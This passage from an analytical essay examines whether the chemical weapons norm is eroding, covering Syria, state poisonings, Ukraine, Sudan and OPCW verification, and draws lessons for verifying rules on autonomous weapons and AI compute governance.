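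Obama called for air strikes and then asked Congress to approve them. Before it voted, the US secretary of state, John Kerry, indicated that Syria could avoid an attack by giving up its arsenal, and Russia took up the idea. Syria joined the CWC on 14 October, and by August 2014 other countries had destroyed its declared stockpile at sea or abroad. The deal certainly removed more sarin than a few missiles would have. Price (2013) argued at the time that the largest gas attack in 25 years was strengthening the taboo, because both sides in the war denied using gas and much of the world reacted with outrage.

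The Syrian government resumed chemical attacks within eight months, this time with chlorine. Chlorine is cheap, the treaty does not control its sale, and the army could put it into the improvised barrel bombs that its helicopters already dropped. The fullest count comes from Schneider and Lütkefend (2019), *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. They accepted a report if at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources supported it. Schneider and Lütkefend (2020), *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare*, updates the figures. SNHR's count, published with the two official counts given below, is lower.

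| Who counted | Attacks | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Lütkefend | 349 | Credible reports, out of 519 made by May 2020 |
| SNHR | 222 | Attacks that the group documented, 2012–2024 |
| OPCW fact-finding mission | 43 | Confirmed use, out of 58 incidents investigated |
| UN Commission of Inquiry | at least 32 | Attacks by the government |

The numbers seem to differ mainly because the groups required different amounts of proof and could investigate different numbers of incidents. Schneider and Lütkefend, like SNHR, attribute about 98% of attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State.

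Schneider and Lütkefend date around 90% of the attacks to the period after Ghouta, so judged by frequency, the norm collapsed just after its greatest diplomatic success. But SNHR counts 1,514 people killed by government chemical attacks in the whole war, three quarters of them at Ghouta. The other 216 attacks killed about 370 people, an average of fewer than two each. Schneider and Lütkefend point out that a less lethal agent was less likely to make international headlines. The Syrian government had apparently learned what the outside world would punish, and it kept below that level most of the time. This is some evidence that the norm still constrained the government, but the same behavior might also shrink the norm until it covers only mass killing with nerve agents.

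Chlorine was useful despite its low lethality. It injured more than 5,000 people, overloaded hospitals and drove residents out of the cellars that protected them from high explosive. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that chlorine, along with sieges and barrel bombs, helped the government wear down opposition towns until they surrendered. SNHR's director, Fadel Abdulghany, likewise sees the weapons as tools of terror and forced displacement more than of battlefield gain. Like the Ethiopians in 1936, the victims had little protection and could not retaliate with chemical weapons.

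Other governments responded unevenly. In 2016 a joint UN-OPCW mechanism with a mandate to name those responsible blamed the Syrian government for at least three attacks and the Islamic State for one. Russia rejected the findings, repeatedly used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, and in November 2017 vetoed the mechanism's renewal. Russia and China had already blocked a referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court in 2014.

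The punishment that did come was military. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017, three days after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. A year later, government helicopters dropped chlorine cylinders on two apartment buildings in Douma, and the gas killed at least 43 people. The United States, Britain and France responded with a larger strike.

Price treated the 2017 strike as strong evidence for the taboo, since the taboo had moved even President Trump to act. But the strike failed as a deterrent within a year. The 2018 strike looks more successful. As of January 2019, Schneider and Lütkefend had found no credible attack since Douma, and the last one in their updated record is a chlorine rocket attack near the village of Kbanah in May 2019. But the government may have stopped mainly because it had won around Damascus. Douma was the last rebel-held town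 outside the city, and more than a third of the attacks Schneider and Lütkefend had confirmed were in the Damascus area.

Bentley (2016), in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, argues that politicians used the taboo to advance their own policies, and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. One of her chapters concerns what she calls "false hierarchies". A government that draws its red line at gas implies that it can tolerate other ways of killing civilians, and the same helicopters that dropped chlorine dropped far more high explosive. Her objection to the norm's effects in Syria doesn't show that it has lost its force, since politicians still found it worth exploiting. But if they enforce it only when that suits them, other governments may come to treat accusations of gas use as propaganda.

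In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote, because the government had repeatedly failed to meet its obligations. They had never done this to a member before. The vote came nearly eight years after Ghouta and almost two years after the last recorded attack.

### Poison as a means of murder

In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on Kim Jong-nam's face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he soon died. In March 2018 Russian agents tried to kill Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. The Novichok had been in a perfume bottle, which the agents left in a public place. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to Skripal, died after handling the bottle. A British inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death.

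The opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020 and died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his remains. Epibatidine was first found in a South American frog and is more toxic than VX, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s. The director-general confirmed that killing someone with it counts as using a chemical weapon, whether the poison came from a frog or a laboratory. Britain's representative, Chris Rampling, quoted his foreign secretary's view that only Russia had the means, motive and opportunity in his *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

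FPRI's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons*, an analysis from an American think tank, cites the attacks on Kim and Skripal and the chemical attacks in Syria as proof that the ban is "eroding fast". Its argument is based on how often states break the rule and how rarely they face consequences, while Price's is based on what states say and how strongly others condemn violators. They disagree less than it seems, because FPRI mostly describes a loss of facticity (compliance in practice), and Price describes the survival of validity (acceptance of the rule).

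The murders are worrying for a narrower reason, which is that a government can deny a violation while wanting to be suspected of it. This gives it some of the benefit of an open violation without having to defend one. North Korea and Russia both deny the murders, but VX in a busy airport and a Soviet-era nerve agent in an English city are conspicuous choices, and both governments may have wanted their enemies to guess. Epibatidine looks like the opposite choice, since few laboratories would think to look for it. More than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats after the Skripal attack, an unusually strong response, but this did not prevent the poisonings of Navalny.

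Secret killing with poison is also the oldest practice that the norm condemns. These cases are therefore better evidence of how secret services use poison than of whether generals regard gas as an ordinary weapon. The war in Ukraine is a better test of generals' views of gas.

### Irritants and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The OPCW has sent three technical missions to Ukraine, and they reported in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), laboratories found CS in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected along the front line. Soldiers may not use CS as a weapon. Ukraine had asked only for help identifying the chemicals, so the missions did not determine who had used them.

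In May 2024 the US State Department also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that is much more dangerous than tear gas. The Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russian use of it had become widespread, and the Dutch defence minister linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to chemical attacks. Ukraine then claimed around 9,000 chemical attacks since the invasion. Even if the true figure is a fraction of that, it would exceed every count for Syria. Soldiers typically drop gas grenades from drones to drive opponents out of a trench and into the path of other weapons.

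Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. In July 2025 it asked the OPCW for a technical visit of its own. *Следствие везли* (Fenin 2026), a Russian newspaper article, reports that Moscow hopes experts will come in 2027. By March 2026, according to the OPCW, allegations on both sides were still increasing. This kind of propaganda depends on the norm, because accusing Ukraine would be pointless if nobody objected to chemical weapons.

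This case nonetheless looks most like real erosion. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, appears to have used banned chemicals routinely for years to clear trenches, against an army that other governments support and whose complaints they believe. The chemicals are mild enough that few people outside Ukraine pay attention. A decade ago, E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* argued that defenders of the norm avoid awkward cases to protect the rule's clarity, and so neglect the area where it can quietly weaken. The article mostly discussed incapacitating agents, such as the gas that killed at least 125 hostages when Russian forces used it to end the Moscow theatre siege in 2002. The same argument applies well to tear gas, because police everywhere have it and soldiers can easily come to think of it as something other than a chemical weapon.

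### Accusations against Sudan and the Houthis

In 2025, the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons the year before and imposed sanctions. Former investigators see a "very strong" circumstantial case that the army dropped chlorine bombs at the al-Jaili oil refinery (Harding 2026, *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used*). In 2017, Price had already mentioned worrying allegations against Sudan.

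Sudan's government has responded like a state that wants to be seen as a good member, setting up a national committee to look into the claims. In July 2026 it said the committee was never meant to replace the OPCW's own procedures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Britain has called on Sudan to publish the committee's findings. In October Belgium complained that Sudan's answers did not match the seriousness of the evidence, according to Sky News Arabia's *5 دول تصعّد ضد بورتسودان داخل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* (2026). The OPCW said in March that it had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and that its staff cannot start such an inquiry on their own.

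In late October 2026 Yemen's government accused the Houthi movement, which controls much of the country, of firing toxic substances into the besieged city of Taiz. *How suspected use of chemical weapons in Taiz raise fears* (Ali Ahmad, 2026) reports that civilians struggled to breathe and lost consciousness after artillery and rocket attacks. The National's *Yemen investigating 'toxic substances' allegedly used by Houthis in Taiz* (2026) attributes the reports of suffocation to government forces, a party to the war. Smoke and dust from ordinary explosions can also leave people gasping. Schneider and Lütkefend found that Syrian medical workers sometimes mistook such patients for gas victims. An independent investigation would be needed to establish whether toxic substances were used in Taiz.

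The use of chemical weapons seems to have spread. In the 1960s and again in the 1980s, one government at a time used lethal gas on a large scale. Since 2012 Syria, the Islamic State, North Korea and Russia have all used banned chemicals, according to evidence that most governments accept, and Sudan and the Houthis face serious accusations. Better detection must explain some of the increase, because phones, drones and trained local doctors now record attacks that would have gone unnoticed in Yemen in 1965. But it's hard to believe that it explains all of it.

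### Frequent or normal

In November 2026 the OPCW's head warned about the normalisation of chemical weapons. The US secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, had already raised this worry after Khan Shaykhun, when he said that if nobody responded, Assad would in effect be "normalizing the use of chemical weapons" for others to copy.

Chemical weapons can be used often without becoming normal weapons. Armies parade normal weapons, publish manuals for them and give medals to those who use them well. But every government accused of using chemical weapons since 2012 has denied it, and so did the Islamic State, which advertised most of its other cruelties. Price concludes that chemical weapons remain an aberration. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (2019) applied indicators much like Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's and found no overall trend towards erosion.

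That judgement predates most of the Ukrainian evidence, and denial is weaker evidence than Price suggests. Assad had seen American missiles land, so he had good reason to deny using gas whether or not he was ashamed of it. Denial also gives allies an excuse to do nothing. Russia could block action on Syria for years without having to argue that gas was acceptable. A norm gives people under attack very little protection if everyone endorses it but a powerful state can break it and formally deny doing so.

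Evidence from the OPCW's conference in The Hague in November 2026 is similarly mixed. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026) that Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, losing to Poland and Estonia, though it still received 46 votes. According to Telyashev (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*, Russia's envoy complained that a politically united bloc now held more than a third of the seats. The envoy went beyond denying the facts and attacked the institution, but did so in the name of the convention's principles. The defeat also reflects anger over the invasion of Ukraine, so it was not simply a penalty for using chemical weapons.

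allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that Sudan will lose its seat when the new terms begin in May 2027. Rwanda, which faces no such accusations, lost its seat in the same vote, so ordinary rotation may partly explain Sudan's loss. Sudan's delegation reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to the convention at the conference, according to the state news agency's account in allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026).

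No state has left the CWC, which is the best sign for the norm. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, saying openly that they needed the weapon against Russia. These democracies have good records on arms control, yet they disputed the validity of the landmine ban itself. None of them suggested leaving the CWC, although they face the same threat and Russia's reported use of gas might have given them a pretext. A sceptic could reply that landmines would help to defend a border and gas would not, so the comparison supports the view that states reject chemical weapons for their low utility as much as the view that they reject them because of stigma.

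Syria's conduct since rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 also counts in the norm's favour. The new government admitted the OPCW team that identifies perpetrators, which Assad had kept out since its creation in 2018. It has also handed over 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages. Its diplomats in The Hague helped SNHR hold an event on accountability for past attacks. The OPCW now has a permanent presence in Damascus, and inspectors have confirmed that the old government deliberately hid parts of its programme.

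Enforcement in Syria is still incomplete. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, apparently for scrap. The Syrian authorities said they would investigate. They are also holding Brigadier General Adnan Aboud Hilweh, whom SNHR describes as one of the main officers responsible for the Ghouta attack, but by May 2026 nobody had announced a trial. Investigators have established the facts of many attacks in Syria, but no court has yet convicted an official for ordering one.

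Assad's successors risk little by condemning him, and they want foreign money and the return of Syria's voting rights at the OPCW. In November 2025 the OPCW said Syria had not yet completed the steps required to regain those rights. Still, the new rulers chose to show that they were fit to join the international community by giving up gas, as governments did after 1918. They would have gained nothing by doing so if the norm had become meaningless.

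### A norm with nothing behind it yet

The chemical weapons norm guides behavior considerably less than it did, but it is still mostly accepted. Autonomous weapons have no specific norm, so evidence about compliance or acceptance would mean something different for them.

Syria's denials were informative because everyone, including Russia, agreed on what Syria should not have done. There is no such agreement about letting a drone choose its own target. An army that does so may keep quiet for security reasons, or it may publish the video. In the early years, frequent use and open boasting would therefore be signs that no norm against autonomous weapons was forming, not that an existing one was eroding. Under Bode and Huelss's argument, they would also help to form a permissive norm.

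The chemical weapons norm's resilience may not carry over to autonomous weapons either. Percy and Sandholtz attribute it to the other rules around a norm. By the time Iraq gassed Halabja, the ban on gas had a century of law, two world wars and a well-known history behind it, and when Syria broke it there was also an organisation with laboratories and inspectors. The promise of 1899 had almost none of this. A new rule on autonomous weapons would start in much the same position, so a single conspicuous violation could harm it more than hundreds of chlorine bombs harmed the CWC. Campaigners could reduce the danger by tying the rule to existing law on protecting civilians.

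Russia has never said that the ban on chemical weapons should not exist, but it opposes any binding rule on autonomous weapons, as do the United States and Israel. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this is also a dispute over validity, and it began before the rule was written. Their theory predicts trouble for an established norm that faces such a dispute, and a new one seems unlikely to do better.

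Violators of a rule on autonomous weapons will probably look for less conspicuous ways to break it. After Ghouta, Syria kept using gas but switched to chlorine, which attracted less attention, and Russia appears to rely mostly on irritants. An army under pressure over autonomous weapons could keep a human check but make it as cursory as the one reported from Gaza. Panke and Petersohn's findings suggest that a vague rule, such as one requiring "meaningful" human control, would survive such evasion, but its meaning would change. A precise rule would make the evasion easier to see and might collapse.

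Rules on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than the chemical weapons ban was in Syria. Assad led a weak state, and punishing him still took two rounds of missile strikes and an eight-year wait for a vote in The Hague. The armies most likely to field autonomous weapons first include those of permanent members of the Security Council, who can veto any Council response. For them the closest precedent is Russia's use of gas in Ukraine, which has led to sanctions, expert reports and failed bids for a committee seat. A government willing to accept those penalties for breaking one of the oldest rules of war would have little to fear from similar penalties for breaking a rule on autonomous weapons.

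## How compliance is checked in chemical plants and could be in software

Syria's former government let inspectors into the sites it had declared under the CWC but hid the rest of its programme until rebels overthrew it. Few arms treaties have a more thorough system for checking whether members keep the rules, and the checks normally take place before anyone has accused a member of breaking them. The system works well for weapons that a government admits to having but much less well for hidden ones, and autonomy is easier to hide than a stock of sarin.

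### What members report

Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government must declare any chemical weapons it has, where it keeps them, which factories made them and how it intends to destroy them. It must also list civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals and update that list every year. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find.

An annex to the treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous each one is and how much industry needs it. The inspection figures below come from a March 2026 statement by the OPCW's director-general.

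| Group | Example | Peaceful use | Reporting starts at | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | Nearly any amount, and a country may hold one tonne at most | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year for most | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many pesticides | Ordinary industry | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 130 |

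Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to make sarin, apart from laboratories that need a little to test masks and antidotes, so the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are very tight. Thiodiglycol is harder to judge because ink makers use it as a solvent, but one reaction turns it into sulfur mustard. Inspectors therefore look at quantities. If a plant bought 40 tonnes in a year, put 25 into ink and has 5 left in its tanks, the manager has to explain what happened to the other 10.

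Phosgene killed many people in the First World War, and plastics factories now make it in enormous amounts. Reporting every kilogram would overwhelm inspectors, so the reporting threshold is high and visits are rare. Chloropicrin, which the United States accuses Russia of using in Ukraine, is in the same schedule as phosgene because farmers use it against soil pests.

Almost two thirds of the 2025 inspections were at plants that make none of the listed chemicals in reportable amounts. These plants matter because of their equipment. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, and sarin also contains fluorine, so a pesticide factory that already handles both could switch to making weapons more easily than a soap factory could. Members have declared several thousand such plants, so at 130 visits a year, inspectors would reach a typical one once every few decades.

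The schedules determine what members report, but the general purpose criterion bans any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon. Chlorine is not on any schedule, so a Syrian waterworks that passed its chlorine to the air force would have broken the treaty without appearing in a declaration.

### Inside the plant

A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals gets about two days' notice and a visit of up to four days. The others get five days' notice and a 24-hour visit. Inspectors walk through the site, read production and purchasing records, and look for equipment that the declared product doesn't need, such as unusually corrosion-resistant reactors or heavy ventilation. They sometimes take samples.

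Companies worry that inspectors will learn how they make their products, and the treaty gives them several protections. A host can cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers. It can also limit laboratory analysis to checking whether a sample contains a scheduled chemical or its breakdown products. The OPCW's portable instruments can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. An inspector can then learn that a tank contains no sarin without learning what is in it.

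This is close to the ideal inspection in Coe and Vaynman's model, which reveals only whether a state is complying. It is possible because sarin is a particular molecule that an instrument can detect among thousands of others.

### Watching the stockpiles disappear

Inspectors watched weapons much more closely than factories. While a destruction plant was running, they stayed on site day and night. They counted shells as workers brought them out of storage, tracked them through destruction with cameras and sensors, and checked that what came out was no longer a weapon.

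By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, more than nine tenths of which had belonged to Russia and the United States. Both countries missed the original deadline of 2007 and the extended one of 2012, but no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention used the delay as a reason to stop destroying its own weapons. In October 2025, inspectors made a final visit to the Blue Grass site in Kentucky to verify the disposal of leftover weapon parts. In China, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared chemical weapons that its army abandoned there in the Second World War.

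Verifying the destruction of declared chemical weapons is a remarkable achievement, but even a perfect count of them can miss a few grams of an undeclared agent. Inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Less than six months later, Russian agents used Novichok, which Russia had never declared, in Salisbury.

### The inspection that nobody requests

Any member of the treaty that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection of any place in that member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, reports that the 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection. Stopping one takes a three-quarters majority, so at least 31 members would have to object. The accused government gets as little as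 12 hours' warning that a team is coming.

After the team lands, it goes to the edge of the site and watches the exits, but the host can wait up to 108 hours after the team's arrival before letting it inside. A guilty government might have about five days to clean up. It would struggle to move large stocks of shells unseen in that time, but it could empty a laboratory by the second day.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years, probably for political reasons. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can cite an official report in its defence. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it risks a challenge against its own bases in return. Governments have also had less confrontational options, such as bilateral consultations, the special teams for Syria, or the technical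 visits that Ukraine requested. Each year without a request has probably made the first one look more hostile.

The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but there is no way to tell. The states accused in recent years do not seem to have feared one.

### Syria's unfinished declaration

Syria's original declaration was so incomplete that OPCW staff have been raising questions about it since 2014. By March 2026 they had identified 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared or whose fate inspectors could not verify.

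The new government's cooperation has shown how much the old one kept back. More than 100 places may have had a role in the programme. Between March 2025 and March 2026 inspectors visited 20 of them, some more than once, and concluded that at least two probably belonged in the declaration. At that pace, visiting the rest would take about four more years. A sample taken at one site in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. Samples from another site showed signs of nerve agents.

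A government's cooperation does not guarantee that inspectors can secure the evidence. In August 2025, experts from the Assad-era programme told the OPCW about 75 cylinders near Aleppo, which later vanished. The OPCW had advised the authorities to leave them in place, but the area was too unsafe to visit until January.

A few months later, in May 2026, inspectors confirmed that the search had found undeclared weapons, which the weapons scholar Koblentz counts as important progress in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls the destruction, which Syrian authorities carried out,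 the first such effort since 2014.

The inspectors' suspicion, held for a decade, that Syria was lying about its chemical weapons was a success. But they could not prove the extent of the lying until a war removed the government, and much of the new information then came from former employees and their files.

### A quarter of the budget missing

The work in Syria depends on money the OPCW may not have. Tammy Bruce, the deputy US ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the search for Assad's weapons was costly and "no easy task", and she backed the OPCW's appeal for donations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. Koblentz reports that by October 2026 the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

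In November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that unpaid American dues were the main cause. Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December to take stock, and the destruction of munitions in Syria might also have to stop.

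Other donors have given much smaller amounts. Germany gave €1.4 million (Hadawe, 2026, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*) and Britain gave €585,000 (Ali, 2026, *UK provides €585,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*). Together these gifts equal about a tenth of the shortfall, and both are for work in Syria rather than for the general budget.

Late payments forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserve in 2025, before the American arrears. In March 2026 its head warned that travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing the 210 industry inspections planned for the year. According to SIPRI, members have been too divided for several years to agree on a budget by consensus. An inspection system for autonomous weapons would need money from some of the same governments, and those with the largest autonomous arsenals might also be its largest funders.

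### One drone before and after an update

A small armed drone could carry a camera, a processor and a radio. Its software finds a vehicle, draws a box around it and sends the picture to an operator, and the drone attacks only if the operator presses a key. The army could then install an update that makes the drone attack whenever the software calculates at least a 90% probability that the vehicle is a tank. The operator, if there is one, would only watch.

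The draft definition from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems covers what a system "can" do, so a drone becomes an autonomous weapon when someone installs an update that adds an autonomous mode, even if the crew never switches that mode on. An inspector therefore needs to find out what the drone is able to do, which is hard, though easier than finding out what it did on a particular day.

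Inspectors can learn almost nothing from a drone's airframe, because autonomy has not changed it. By examining the hardware, they can prove only that a drone is unable to choose its own targets. If it has no processor able to run recognition software, a person must be choosing the target or must have entered coordinates before launch. Inspectors could certify such drones quickly under a treaty. But terminal guidance needs an onboard processor, and Ukraine already fits terminal guidance as standard, so few armies at war would accept a rule that allowed only drones without such a processor.

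Reading the code would be more informative. Recognition software usually contains millions of numerical weights that even its makers cannot interpret line by line, but the step that waits for the operator's key is ordinary programming. A competent engineer with the full source code could probably find it, or notice that it was missing.

Confirming that every drone runs the same code, today and next month, is harder. Inspectors could take a cryptographic hash of the approved version, a short string of characters computed from the whole program that changes if anyone alters even one character. They could then pick drones at random from a warehouse and compare hashes. Any mismatch would be strong evidence of a change. But after the inspectors leave, a technician can load a different version in minutes, and front-line units install new software all the time because the enemy keeps changing how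 it hides. By contrast, a government that has destroyed its sarin has to rebuild a factory to get it back. The inspectors in Syria could also find traces of nerve agent at a site that the old programme had abandoned, whereas deleted software may leave no trace on a drone.

Engineers could build the requirement for a human decision into a drone's hardware. A sealed circuit would keep the warhead disarmed until it received a code, valid for one strike, from the operator's console. Inspectors could open a sample of drones and check the circuit. This design would allow terminal guidance, since the operator could send the code while the radio still worked and the software could steer the last few hundred metres. The weak point would be the console, because an army could write a program that sends the code automatically, and the circuit would arm the warhead just as it would for a human operator.

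Records kept on the ground might reveal more. An army that relies on the new mode will probably have tested it without operators, trained crews to use it and issued orders about where they may do so. Staffing is also a useful clue. If one operator supervises 30 drones that reach their targets within the same minute, the operator has an average of two seconds to confirm each target, so it is clear even without reading the code that the confirmation means very little.

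### What a government would keep back

A government might be fairly willing to show visitors the drone itself, since enemies collect the wrecks anyway. It might also let them watch a training course, though it would choose which one.

A government would almost certainly refuse to hand over test records and target-recognition code. These show at what distance the software fails and which camouflage nets or paint patterns defeat it. An enemy with that information could protect its tanks within weeks. Current orders are just as sensitive. The evidence most useful to an inspector is therefore also the evidence whose disclosure would cause the most deaths, so a government could have an honest reason to refuse as well as a dishonest one.

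Following the approach used in chemical inspections, inspectors would use an instrument that gives only a yes or no answer. In principle, a sealed computer could examine the code and report only whether every path to an attack requires the operator's key. Both governments would have to trust the computer, but each would suspect the other of tampering with it. They would also need to know that the code it examined was the code used in the field, so the problem of updates would remain.

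Storing the software is a further risk. In the five months before March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails. One campaign could have given attackers access to confidential information if it had succeeded. Governments have trusted the OPCW with details of their chemical industries, but they would be much more reluctant to hand over the software of weapons they expect to use next year.

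Human witnesses would still be useful, as they were in Syria. Wasil and colleagues describe Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons programme, which employed more than 50,000 people in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors. It came to light only after two scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. A secret autonomous mode would have far fewer potential defectors, perhaps a dozen engineers and the officers who ordered it. But thousands of soldiers would eventually have to use it, and they could expose it by talking or posting videos.

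### Checking something easier to see

If inspectors cannot check whether a person or software decides to attack, a treaty could limit a visible feature that tends to go with the danger, such as explosive payload. A minimum size for self-guided weapons would rule out swarms of tiny drones built to kill people one at a time, and inspectors could check it with only a set of scales.

Because the limit would apply only to autonomous drones, an army could describe its small drones as piloted, and the inspector would again have to read code to check. A limit on all small armed drones would avoid this problem, but Russia and Ukraine depend on them and are unlikely to give them up.

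A cap on numbers has the same defect, and small drones are also hard to count. Armies use them up and replace them so fast that any declared figure would be out of date before inspectors arrived. A count of battleships stayed accurate for a long time because they took years to build and served for decades. Caps could make more sense for large systems, such as uncrewed warships, which are expensive and hard to hide.

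The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC gives humanitarian reasons, arguing, for example, that software could easily attack a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and that a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

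This rule would be easier to check than the others in some respects. Some sensors can hardly detect people. A seeker that homes only on radar signals, like the one in Israel's Harpy, cannot pick out a person as a target, and an inspector could establish that from the hardware. An inspector could also get some evidence from the warhead, because a charge designed to pierce armour differs from one that scatters fragments, but crews can swap warheads in the field. The check is much weaker for drones with cameras. Software must recognise people in order to avoid them, so finding a "person" category in the code would not show whether the drone attacks people or spares them.

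Using a banned autonomous weapon would leave casualties, and a self-guided drone that chased a soldier across an open field would attract attention. But proving that software rather than a pilot controlled it would require an investigation and probably the drone's engagement logs.

### The treaty as a model for AI agreements

Some proposals for governing AI in general use the CWC as a precedent. Wasil and colleagues compare it with agreements on nuclear energy, missiles, exports and biological weapons. Their main lesson is that verification is essential, because inspections made the CWC work and the lack of them undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. They suggest that an AI agreement might require access to code and data centres.

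Wasil and colleagues list the OPCW's authority to hold challenge inspections among the powers that made agreements like the Chemical Weapons Convention effective, but no member state has ever requested one. They also acknowledge that Syria gassed its own people for years while inspectors were in the country. Their account of the Biological Weapons Convention is better supported. When the United States rejected an inspection scheme for that treaty in 2001, the US negotiator objected that a cheat could hide serious work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". That objection applies well to autonomous weapons, because a programmer can write a forbidden software update in any office.

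*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for halting dangerous AI development, cites the CWC alongside nuclear controls. It proposes limiting the computing power used to train a single AI model, through measures such as a registry of advanced chips and devices in the chips that stop a training run above a set size. These compute thresholds resemble the tonnages in the CWC's schedules. Regulators often mention a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would trigger closer scrutiny.

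The comparison has some merit for the largest AI models, because training them takes thousands of expensive chips in large buildings, which are much easier to find than code. But it fails over time. A limit on sarin in kilograms stays meaningful because the lethal dose doesn't change, while better training methods keep reducing the computing power required for a given ability. If the requirement halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years and pass under the limit unnoticed. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise this and propose that experts revise the threshold regularly. They also make the threshold itself the rule, whereas most thresholds in the CWC only determine who has to report, and the ban depends on purpose.

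These measures would do little to control armed drones, because drone recognition software runs on cheap modules and needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power of a leading AI model. Even a chip registry that worked perfectly would not detect it.

### Nothing to inspect in the Geneva text

The GGE adopted its final set of elements for a possible instrument on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a week later (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The text defines the weapons, affirms that the law of war applies, requires human judgement and control, sets out ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and deals with responsibility. The ambassador mentioned no declarations, inspections or body to carry them out.

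According to the ICRC, the July draft called for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for systems whose operation armies could predict, trace and explain. A government that followed these provisions would produce the records an inspector would want, but it would test its own weapons and keep the results itself. Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs in the final week.

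Inspectors also need a standard to check against, such as a tonnage or a molecule in chemical inspections. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Türkiye, according to another United Nations transcript, said that the references to control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control. If each army defines control for itself, the drone with the update could comply in one country and violate the rule in another.

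The CCW has never had inspectors. Members of its amended protocol on landmines must submit annual reports, and a similar report on how each army keeps people in charge of attacks would be a modest first step. Governments would at least have to describe their practice publicly, and later discoveries could contradict them. But nobody would have the right to inspect, and Syria filed false declarations about its chemical weapons for a decade even while inspectors were visiting.

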